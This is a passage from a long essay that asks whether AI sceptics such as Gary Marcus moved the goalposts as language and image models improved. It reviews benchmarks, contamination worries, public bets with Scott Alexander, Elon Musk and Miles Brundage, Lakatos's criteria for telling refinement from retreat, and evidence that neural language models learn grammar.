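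A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported a test that largely settled the matter. It also used only earlier failures, so it could not have found any deterioration either. But GPT-4 got all fifteen right, which selection cannot plausibly explain, since a model with an even chance on each would do that about once in 33,000 attempts.

Some people suspected that OpenAI was fixing published mistakes one at a time. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 to explain spurious correlations involving Donald Trump's tweets. The model had earlier invented reasons, such as that the tweets brought business to North Korea. Later it replied every time that there was no known reason. OpenAI may have corrected that question by hand, but training the model more generally to say when it has no answer could have had the same effect. Marcus also raised the possibility,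 and noted that outsiders could not check because the company kept its training data secret.

### Many critics with different claims

Marcus also objected to being treated as the only sceptic. In his second reply to Alexander he listed others who doubted the approach, for widely different reasons. Melanie Mitchell emphasises the representation of meaning, Judea Pearl thinks the models lack an understanding of causes, and Dieuwke Hupkes studies how well they generalise. Abeba Birhane criticises the objectionable material in data scraped from the internet, and that criticism could be entirely right even if scaling produced human-level intelligence. Marcus repeated his complaint, with a longer list of names, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his reply to a journalist who had presented him as the face of the movement.

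A change in what "the critics" say may therefore reflect only whom reporters quote. When a new model does well on questions about causes, reporters stop calling the critic who said the models could not handle them, and instead call one who objects to the amount of training data. They do this almost automatically, because only objections that nobody has refuted are still worth printing. A reader who wants to know how far to trust sceptics in general should therefore also count the predictions of the critic whom reporters no longer call.

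In a letter answering the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) raises an objection quite unlike Marcus's. Vannacci argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without supposing that they understand anything. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

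No benchmark score could count against this position, and Vannacci has not moved any goalposts. But the standard seems impossible to meet, because a machine's workings always explain its behaviour. By the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience would show that people are not intelligent. Token prediction also describes what a model outputs and what pre-training rewards, but it does not explain how the model arrives at a correct proof.

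The point about many critics is no defence against Alexander's original charge, however. He was discussing one person's lists and one person's conclusions.

### Whether the general claim can be refuted

Alexander replied that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never solve. He imagined a benchmark of every reasoning problem one might put to a person. If GPT-2 solved 20% of it and GPT-3 solved 40%, he asked, why wouldn't some later model solve all of it? Marcus agreed that each version had been better than the last, so he needed a reason to think that the improvement would stop below human level. Alexander also made a comparison of size that he called irresponsible. If the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, then GPT-3 was about a thousandth of its size, and GPT-3's mistakes are weak evidence of what a larger system would do.

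Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He asked whether a child who does only slightly better than GPT-3 has a world model. Young children are worse than adults at practical reasoning, but they aren't missing a part of the brain, and he thought they might be doing the same thing as adults, less well. On this view, a world model develops gradually out of simpler pattern-matching and is not a separate component that a system either has or lacks.

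The comparison is suggestive but very small. With fifteen prompts, those percentages amount to eleven and nine and a half right answers, a difference of one and a half questions. It involved one child, and earlier language models had failed the same prompts, which probably made the test harder for GPT-3 than for her. Similar scores can also have different causes. A child may fail because she has never heard of a defence lawyer, whereas GPT-3 could write fluently about court procedure and still send the lawyer to court in a bathing suit. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who infers from a few silly answers that a system has no model of the world at all.

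Marcus replied that he had offered the failures as evidence and had never claimed proof. Alexander acknowledged the complaint in *Open Thread 228*, and his essay now says that Marcus takes the failures to "provide evidence". Marcus also pointed to BIG-bench, a large set of tests by 442 authors, which found that performance improved with scale on some tasks but not on others. BIG-bench is better evidence for a claim about kinds of task than any list of prompts, because it measures many examples of each kind across models of different sizes. But it covers only models available in 2022, and a score that has stayed flat so far may still rise.

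Whether the claim that "the general problem remains" can be refuted depends on how many failures it takes to count a class as unsolved. If one is enough, nothing could refute the claim, since people also make mistakes in every class on Marcus's list. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected they would. Marcus's and Alexander's theories both allowed for such failures, so finding them could not have shown which theory was right.

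The LessWrong readers who discussed GPT-4 suggested two ways to defend the critics. One was a benchmark that successive models keep failing. It would need new questions every year, because models may train on the old ones, and a group of people to answer the same questions. Its difficulty would also have to stay the same, whereas critics looking for failures naturally try harder questions once models can answer the easy ones. Another reader defended the critics without relying on fixed classes, arguing that nobody knows exactly what makes up human intelligence, so people can only keep looking for important abilities that the models lack. As long as they find some, this reader argued, it is reasonable to say that the models are not there yet.

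This second argument is a good defence of "not yet", but it doesn't support the claim that the method cannot succeed, which needs weaknesses that persist as the models improve. Marcus has used new failures to support both conclusions. His wording has also softened. In 2020 he and Davis wrote that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. In his reply to Newton he accepted that models could now answer the published examples, but maintained that none of the old areas of weakness had been "remotely robustly solved". A system that usually reasons well about physical objects but sometimes makes a stupid mistake would fit the later description and contradict the earlier one. Marcus did ask for reliability in 2019, so the later demand isn't new, but he now uses it to support an argument that originally rested on much more.

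Marcus eventually made a falsifiable prediction. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* was his July 2025 response to Alexander's announcement that an image generator had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Marcus asked the same model, GPT-4o, to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. On the first attempt, it gave the person two arms, the bear two heads, and the bicycle one wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour and predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in language models.

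Marcus suspected that the older prompts had entered the training data. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. If so, contamination does not explain the progress. The stage scene, however, is considerably more complicated than the pictures that image generators failed to produce in 2022. In his new prediction, Marcus specifies a kind of failure and a date, and his hour of searching gives some idea of what "easy" means. The prediction would be stronger if he had also said how complicated a scene may be, since people also lose track of details when a request contains enough of them.

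### Benchmarks and generality in 2026

In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues made a broader version of the same defence in reply to Chen and colleagues. They argue that high scores, even across many benchmarks, do not establish general intelligence, because a benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers with money at stake can train on the test itself or on close imitations of it. They cite medical research by Gu and colleagues in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, which suggests that the models had not needed it, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. This is a larger version of the 2019 Google Translate experiment, and it remains the best part of the critics' case because anyone can repeat it with a new model and could get a different result.

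Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and they cite reports that few companies earn much from it. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and what companies earn from AI depends on how quickly they reorganise their work as well as on how intelligent the software is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down the models' correct proofs of some open mathematical problems, arguing that the models were recombining known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. Mathematical results later in 2026 have made that argument much harder to maintain.

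Their deeper objection is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what produced it. In a summary quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro wrote that the same output can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines". Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of pigeons that Herrnstein and Loveland trained in 1964 to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison by Loru and colleagues, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident answer.

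Chen and colleagues can reasonably reply that behaviour exposed the difference in both examples. People doubt that pigeons can reason about human affairs because pigeons do nothing else that would suggest it, and Loru and colleagues found the models' overconfidence by giving them harder cases. Both examples support using broader tests, and Chen and colleagues were claiming breadth, so it is unfair to say that they rest their case on the Turing test or any other single benchmark. They can also point out that people give different answers when a pollster rewords a question, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. A fair test would compare how much small changes in wording affect models and people on the same questions, but neither side's article reports one.

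## How to tell a better test from a retreat, with three public bets

The psychologist Steven Pinker joined the dispute in June 2022 with a letter that Aaronson published on his blog. Introducing the exchange in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson wrote that Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were struck more by GPT-3's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities. Pinker thought that whether the critics were moving the goalposts depended on which of two questions they were trying to answer. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether making such models bigger is the way to build better AI, or whether they also need different mechanisms, such as a store of facts and explicit rules for reasoning about them.

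The questions are related, because a model that can't do something people do is a poor theory of how they do it. But an aeroplane can outperform a bird without flying like one. Likewise, psychologists might learn little about the mind from a machine that used language as well as people do.

On the scientific question, Pinker regarded a stream of new tests as ordinary research. He saw the prompts that Marcus and Davis had collected as probes of a hypothesis, and he did not think their case had to rest on them. As scientists learn more about something, they need more sensitive instruments, so it makes no sense to fix one benchmark permanently. He also had evidence that did not depend on trick questions and would hold even if GPT-3 had answered correctly that grape juice is safe to drink. Children learn to talk from far less language than GPT-3 needed, and they depend on the people and things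 around them. Hearing children of deaf parents, for example, do not pick up speech from radio and television. A toddler's baby talk also looks very different from what a half-trained GPT produces.

His answer to the engineering question was easier to prove wrong. Asked in effect whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and nine months later GPT-4 got all fifteen of Alexander's prompts right. He also thought "general intelligence" was meaningless. In his view, intelligence is the use of information to attain a goal in some environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected only "better and better gadgets". A single model in 2026 writes software, solves research mathematics and learns unfamiliar games, which does not fit that expectation well. But Pinker admitted that his intuitions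 about large networks had already proved wrong. He also wrote in advance that even a model without the blunders would not show that human language works like GPT, so he can keep that claim without moving the goalposts.

### Which objections answer which question

Chomsky's objection about grammar is scientific. He wants to explain why some sentences are grammatical and others are not, and a machine that writes flawless English might not help explain that. The data gap that Frank described also began as a scientific puzzle, about how children learn language from so little data. It becomes an engineering problem only if developers run short of text, or if a customer needs a system that can learn a new job from a few examples.

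nostalgebraist's forecast about abstract reasoning belongs to engineering, because it concerned what bigger models would be able to do. So does most of the argument about reliability. Someone who relies on a model to check drug doses needs the right answer every time and has no particular interest in whether it thinks like a pharmacist. Bisk and colleagues straddle the two. Their claim that meaning depends on experience is about language and minds, but they used it to argue that more hardware and data were the wrong way forward.

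Much of the suspicion about goalposts comes from people who switch from one question to the other. Marcus's first article on GPT-2 opened with Locke and innate knowledge and ended by recommending investment in different approaches. When later models passed his tests, the recommendation looked worse, but the theory of how children learn was hardly affected. When Marcus goes back to talking about children, people who remember the recommendation will see a retreat, while those who remember the theory will think he is repeating himself. Pinker's generous description of the prompts fits the theory much better than it fits the recommendation.

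Enthusiasts make the reverse inference. Alexander noted that GPT-3 and a five-year-old scored similarly on some prompts, and suggested that the two might be doing the same kind of thing. Test scores alone are weak evidence for that claim about minds. A critic who was right about children can still have made a wrong engineering forecast, and a product's success doesn't settle how people think.

### What separates refinement from retreat

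Philosophers of science faced a similar problem long before language models. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists rarely give up a theory at the first contrary result, and that they are often right not to. They protect its central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away existing results.

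The history of astronomy has an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of it. Mercury also strayed, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's path. Astronomers could tell which proposal was right because Le Verrier had said where to look for each planet.

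The critics' central claim is that general intelligence needs something beyond patterns learned from text. "GPT cannot count trophies" was a supporting claim. On Lakatos's view, they can replace it and keep the central claim, provided the new supporting claim also predicts something. He even allowed people to keep working in a degenerating programme, as long as they did not deny its poor record.

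Psychologists who design tests call a test valid for some purpose if good evidence supports the conclusions people draw from its scores. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that benchmarks for language models mostly lack such evidence. People who practise part of an IQ test do better on it, but their scores then predict less about how they will do on other tasks. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for models, because developers can adapt a model's design, data and training to a test.

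One of Fodor's examples is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts did about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. Language models scored about the same on both groups of questions. What makes a question hard for a person apparently did not make it hard for a model, so the same score may mean different things for people and models. This is good evidence on Pinker's scientific question, but it doesn't show that the models' answers were less useful.

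Fodor's doubts about mathematics have held up less well. In February 2025 he questioned whether FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, measured real mathematical ability, since it grades only the final answer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and in the same month OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the famous Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. A model could not have produced that proof by guessing numerical answers, so high scores in mathematics were better evidence of ability than Fodor allowed.

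Together, Lakatos's distinction and the idea of validity suggest five questions to ask about a critic who proposes a new test:

- Did the critic write the claim down beforehand? If it first appears after a model has passed, nobody can tell whether the critic had always held it.
- Does the critic concede the old result, including any prediction that failed?
- Is the reason for the new test independent of the model's success? "Chess can be won by searching through moves" was true before Deep Blue played Kasparov. "A machine can do it, so it doesn't take intelligence" is not an independent reason.
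- Could the new claim turn out to be wrong, by some date and in a way that other people can check?
- Would the critic hold people to the same standard?

Conceding the old result matters most, because a critic who does so has not moved the goalposts, even if the next claim is vague. Giving models tests designed for people makes it hard to invent a stricter standard for machines. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this with adapted versions of psychologists' cognitive batteries, to see whether a model has the versatility of a well-educated adult. But Fodor points out that machines can do many things that take intelligence in people, such as playing chess, without being generally intelligent, so a critic may reasonably use different tests for models and people. The critic still can't treat one silly mistake as proof that a model understands nothing while excusing the same mistake in a person.

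The questions apply to enthusiasts as well. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society noted, neither gave a definition or a test, so nobody can check whether they would have named the same standard a year earlier.

### The image bet

Alexander describes his first bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could usually include the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. If the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought they showed the lack of an internal world model and wrote that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard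 as building human-level AI.

They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained-glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a factory, where a man is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a desert, which a child is crossing on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
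- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. A prompt counted as solved if at least one of the ten matched it in every detail, and Alexander needed three solved prompts to win. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, agreed to settle any dispute.

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Commenters objected. Edwin Chen, who ran a company that employs people to label data for AI developers, had his team grade the pictures. The team passed only one of the three prompts that Alexander had claimed. Alexander accepted the ruling and agreed to wait.

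| Date | Model | Prompts solved | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | The right objects, combined wrongly |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | The llama's bell looked like a globe, and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | No bell on the llama's tail and no key in the raven's mouth |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, by Alexander's own count | The raven picture was not stained glass, and the fox had no lipstick |
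| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Branwen accepted the ball as red because of the picture's yellow tint |

Like Alexander, other optimists had expected success too soon. Metaculus, a forecasting site, opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* in December 2022. The 85 people who took part put the chance at 90%, but no model won the bet that year. So the record shows that the ability improved steadily but took longer to arrive than enthusiasts had expected.

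Vitor conceded. According to Alexander, he also complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms to get around the models' limitations and had declared victory too soon. Some early models refused to draw people, so the two had agreed to accept robots instead. Neither complaint affects the final result, which came from a newer model at the agreed date. The original argument is harder to defend, because either drawing these scenes requires an internal world model and GPT-4o has something like one, or it doesn't and the failures of 2022 were never good evidence that a world model was missing.

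Marcus agreed that Alexander had won, and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he disputed the opening sentence of the essay, in which Alexander described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He called this a motte and bailey, a term Alexander had helped to popularise, which means establishing a modest claim that is easy to defend and then taking credit for a bolder one. Here the modest claim was that a model could draw five particular scenes, and the bolder one was that it could build any scene from its parts.

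The terms of the bet support Marcus more than he pointed out. Alexander needed only three correct images out of fifty, each for a different prompt. Suppose a model draws a scene correctly one time in ten, independently on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries at a prompt is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and its chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. A model that failed nine times out of ten would therefore probably have won Alexander the bet. GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which is much better than the bet required, but five scenes are a small sample.

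Alexander also reported in the same essay that GPT-4o failed on a harder prompt, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a red basketball and reads a newspaper while a raven with a key in its mouth sits on its shoulder. He admitted that a smart person can carry out an arbitrarily complicated request. He guessed that the model was like someone who has heard a long request once and must hold it all in memory, but he acknowledged that the model has the text in front of it the whole time.

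Marcus's second argument was about contamination. He wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid, since a generative model can memorise anything and a developer can create extra training data to fix any known problem. The five prompts were public for three years before the deadline. Results on other tests show that the worry is reasonable. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions that were already public but only 26% of new ones the testers generated, although the new questions may also have been harder.

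Contamination explains rather little of this bet's outcome. Developers who had trained on the five prompts would probably not have needed three years, and DALL-E 3 was still failing three of them after eighteen months. GPT-4o also handled similar prompts Alexander tried, and Marcus himself gave another example in which the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. Still, the two sides could have avoided the argument by having Branwen write five new prompts on the last day.

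Marcus does fairly well on the five questions in this episode. He had argued in writing since June 2022 that success on particular prompts would not show general ability, and he conceded the result. Contamination is also an independent reason for new tests, because it inflates scores but can't explain a failure. His own stage scene, with its three-headed bear and wheelless bicycle, was also fair by human standards, because most people with the list in front of them could draw a bear with the right number of heads, even if badly.

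But Marcus's general argument against Alexander also applies to his own earlier work. Marcus wrote that a few successes cannot establish a broad ability, and he cited the psychologist John R. Anderson's point that many mechanisms can produce the same answer. By that reasoning, a few failures, like those he published in 2020, cannot establish that an ability is absent.

His prediction that failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 has just over a year to run. He named no judge and no fixed set of prompts, so there is no official score for the image models of 2026. A model that drew the stage scene perfectly would not refute him, because he predicted only that people would easily find some failure. The fairest check would be to repeat his search by having several people each spend an hour with the best model of December 2027 and seeing whether they find half a dozen failures, as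 he did. Alexander expected the problem to go away once a model could draw part of a picture, check it against the request and continue. Agents already write software in much this way.

### The offer to Elon Musk

In late May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. He defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had brought the term into its current use, said he was happy with the definition. Marcus then listed five things, adapted from criteria he had written with Davis, that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029:

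- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just joining existing libraries together
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check

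Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Others added money, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus publicised the larger stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). A week after the original offer, Musk had not replied.

This was a much better claim than the lists of failed prompts because Marcus wrote it down years ahead, gave it a date, and said how much success would count against him. Most of the tasks were also fair to ask of a person, except the code, since professional programmers do not reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. By early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected him to lose, putting the chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030 at about 96%.

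In June 2024 Marcus tightened the terms by requiring that one system do all three tasks, because three separate systems would not count as general. His reason is good, since the original offer was about general intelligence, and he dated the addition and marked it as a later clarification. But the original wording did not mention a single system, so a bettor who had accepted in 2022 could have objected. The change will probably make little difference, since one model can now take in text, film and mathematics.

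Musk has been less careful with his own predictions. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes him saying in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus objected that Musk had quietly pushed back the date. The two claims differ slightly, but Musk did not explain what had happened to the first. Moving a deadline without a concession deserves the same criticism as moving a goalpost. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars both times and got no response.

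The bet Marcus proposed in 2024 was also much easier for him to win than the one in 2022. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* he explained that he and a co-backer would need to find only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. That was a fair reply to Musk's enormous claim, but the same test would be unfair to someone who claimed only that AI had become as generally capable as an ordinary adult.

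### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus found someone willing to bet at the end of 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, agreed to a list of ten tasks, and the two set the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Someone taking Brundage's side at those odds should be about 91% sure of winning, but each man has promised to donate his stake whatever happens, so the odds mostly signal Brundage's confidence. But early in 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

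A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion and may consult anyone. Under the terms, they must judge whether a task is feasible with about a million dollars of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, just as people study before they write a screenplay.

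Four of the ten tasks repeat the 2022 list almost word for word. Marcus and Brundage dropped the cooking task because they did not want the bet to depend on robotics. The table combines the two lists. Its last column is an estimate, since the judges have not ruled on anything.

| Task | 2022 offer | 2024 bet | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film (and, in 2024, know when to laugh) | Yes | Yes | Probably met for plot and motives, while humour is harder to judge |
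| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Yes | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | No | Yes | Open: the writing is good enough, but errors remain a problem |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes | Close, judging by small puzzle games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Yes | Open, for the same reason as the biographies |
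| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes | Yes | Open: the length is no obstacle, but "bug-free" is |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | Yes | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | Yes | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | No | Yes | Arguably met in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into computer-checkable form | Yes | Yes | Probably met |
| Cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Yes | No | Not met |

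The evidence on games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation and built tools to help it play. These games are much smaller than most commercial ones, and ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. But the task was meant mostly to test how quickly a system can learn the rules of an unknown world.

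Marcus and Brundage adopted a clearer version of the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system must successfully translate all twenty papers in a set drawn from different areas, each relying on results that are already in existing libraries of formal mathematics or can be reached with limited extra reading. GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof, which suggests that systems should now be able to formalise much more ordinary papers. The proof also bears on the discovery task, because solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations is surely work of the highest calibre. However, the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much people contributed.

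The kitchen task is the clearest failure on either list. In September 2026 Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no deployed humanoid robot was close to 1% as productive as a person. Even so, if Musk had accepted the bet offered in 2022, he would probably be winning it because of the film, novel and proof tasks.

Brundage's position is more precarious. Even if AI can do all six tasks from films to code, he still needs two of the last four. If AI can write neither a prize-worthy book nor a prize-worthy screenplay, he has to win every other item, including three that he could lose over a single invented fact, nonexistent court case or software bug. The outcome therefore depends largely on how strictly the judges interpret words like "reliably".

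Marcus interprets them very strictly. On 2 September 2026 he wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved looked to be "approximately zero". A day later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new model was by several reports a genuine advance, but that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. There had been no formal rulings, so zero was defensible as a count of those, but it already understated what the models could do, at least for novels. The proofs and games have since made it harder to defend.

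The 2024 list also sets a higher bar than the 2022 one. A system that could follow films and novels, write the code and formalise the proofs would have comfortably beaten Marcus under the 2022 terms, but would score only four out of ten under the 2024 terms. Raising the bar isn't a retreat as long as he honours the 2022 offer on its own terms. He and Brundage described eight out of ten as strong evidence of general intelligence, but never said that a system with a lower score must lack it. That rule would exclude most people, because reaching eight requires success at two of the four hardest tasks, and very few people have written a Pulitzer-calibre book or made a Nobel-calibre discovery, let alone both.

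## From grammar to understanding

Almost everyone who criticises language models in 2026 agrees that they write good English. Some critics had always expected this, so they were not changing their position when they turned from grammar to understanding. Others had said that no such machine could learn grammar, and they needed to admit they were wrong before raising the new objection.

### Who denied that models could learn grammar

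Chomsky's most famous argument compares two strings, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical. In 1957 he reasoned that neither string had probably ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from the language. This is true of a model that only counts the sequences it has seen, but not of models that learn which words behave alike and can therefore estimate how probable a new combination is. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model of this sort on newspaper text, and the first string came out about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

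Chomsky was right, though, that a grammatical sentence need not be a probable one. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald point out in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025) that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^-49 and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^-55. The ungrammatical string is 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Experimenters therefore compare sentences that differ only in grammar. They might give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. A model that relies on the nearest noun will get this wrong, because "cabinet" is singular.

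Tal Linzen and colleagues ran such tests in 2016 and found that neural networks had learned the basics of agreement. Two years later, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues used nonsense in Chomsky's style so that meaning couldn't help. One example was "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", which should continue with "sleep", not "sleeps". The networks still did well in several languages. On one set of sentences like the one about the keys, GPT-2 gave the right verb a higher probability after every plural subject and after 79% of singular ones. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

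An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues makes it hard to explain these results as memorization. They trained networks on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always next to each other, so the text fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the noun just before it. When tested on sentences with other nouns between subject and verb, the networks made the verb agree with its subject, as people do.

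Several critics had said that statistical learning would not get this far. In 2015 Martin Everaert, Chomsky and others argued that it could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless somebody built formal structure into the learner. Pinker made a more specific claim in 2019, writing that GPT-2 forgot how it had begun a sentence and so would not consistently finish it with the necessary agreement. He was describing an existing model's grammar, and the agreement tests largely contradict him.

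Marcus (2001) had been more careful in *The Algebraic Mind*, where he complained that audiences kept taking him for an opponent of all connectionism, the older name for modelling the mind with neural networks. He opposed only multilayer perceptrons, a class of network that starts with very little structure and learns by back-propagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. He thought the mind uses general rules that apply to any member of a category, builds complex representations out of simpler ones, and distinguishes individuals from kinds. His standard example of a rule was the English past tense, since speakers can add "-ed" to a verb they have just made up. He argued that a neural network could in principle implement such rules and that the networks that did so would be the best models of people, though he said he could not rule out alternatives nobody had proposed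 yet.

So GPT-2 did not refute the book, but it is still awkward for Marcus because it learns by back-propagation and has no built-in grammar. In those two respects it resembles the networks he opposed more than the ones he recommended, although its design is more elaborate than a multilayer perceptron's.

### GPT-2 as evidence about the mind

nostalgebraist, whose 2021 forecast about abstract reasoning fared so badly, had earlier attacked the critics from the other side. In an essay written in 2019, the blogger recalled reading Pinker and Marcus as a teenager, when researchers struggled to model even the past tense on its own. Marcus had surveyed 21 networks built for that one task. Some of them produced errors that children rarely make, such as "ated", which adds the regular ending to an irregular form. GPT-2 handled irregular verbs, agreement, nested clauses and style all at once, and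 after some extra training on Vladimir Nabokov's books it wrote passages that nostalgebraist thought would have been good coming from Nabokov.

In 2001 Marcus had told researchers to ask what design features a network needs to capture the facts of language, rather than whether some network could capture them. nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 was the evidence he had asked for, because either its design met every condition for writing well, including compositionality, or a machine could write well without compositionality. Scientists had learned something important about language in either case. But Marcus and Pinker were mostly discussing whether GPT-2 was a step towards AI. In September 2019 Marcus objected that deep learning had no direct way of handling compositionality, though by his own earlier argument a network might handle it indirectly.

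In the essay, nostalgebraist admitted that GPT-2 gave equivocal results on the wug test, in which a child who has seen one "wug" must say what two of them are called. He compared GPT-2 to an animal that can run but not walk, and thought psychologists should find such an animal fascinating.

About a year later nostalgebraist withdrew part of the argument. The essay had suggested that GPT-2's network design, the transformer, was specially suited to language, and that Marcus's programme had in a sense succeeded without his noticing. But in 2020 OpenAI found that transformers also worked well on images, video and mathematics, and its results made it more plausible that an older design could match GPT-2 given enough data and computation. nostalgebraist also admitted exaggerating how closely the transformer resembled what Marcus wanted, which was much closer to deliberately building in knowledge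 of language. The correction did not affect the complaint that researchers were ignoring valuable evidence. If anything, it made GPT-2 more troublesome for nativists, because less of the model's success could be attributed to built-in structure.

### Formal and functional competence

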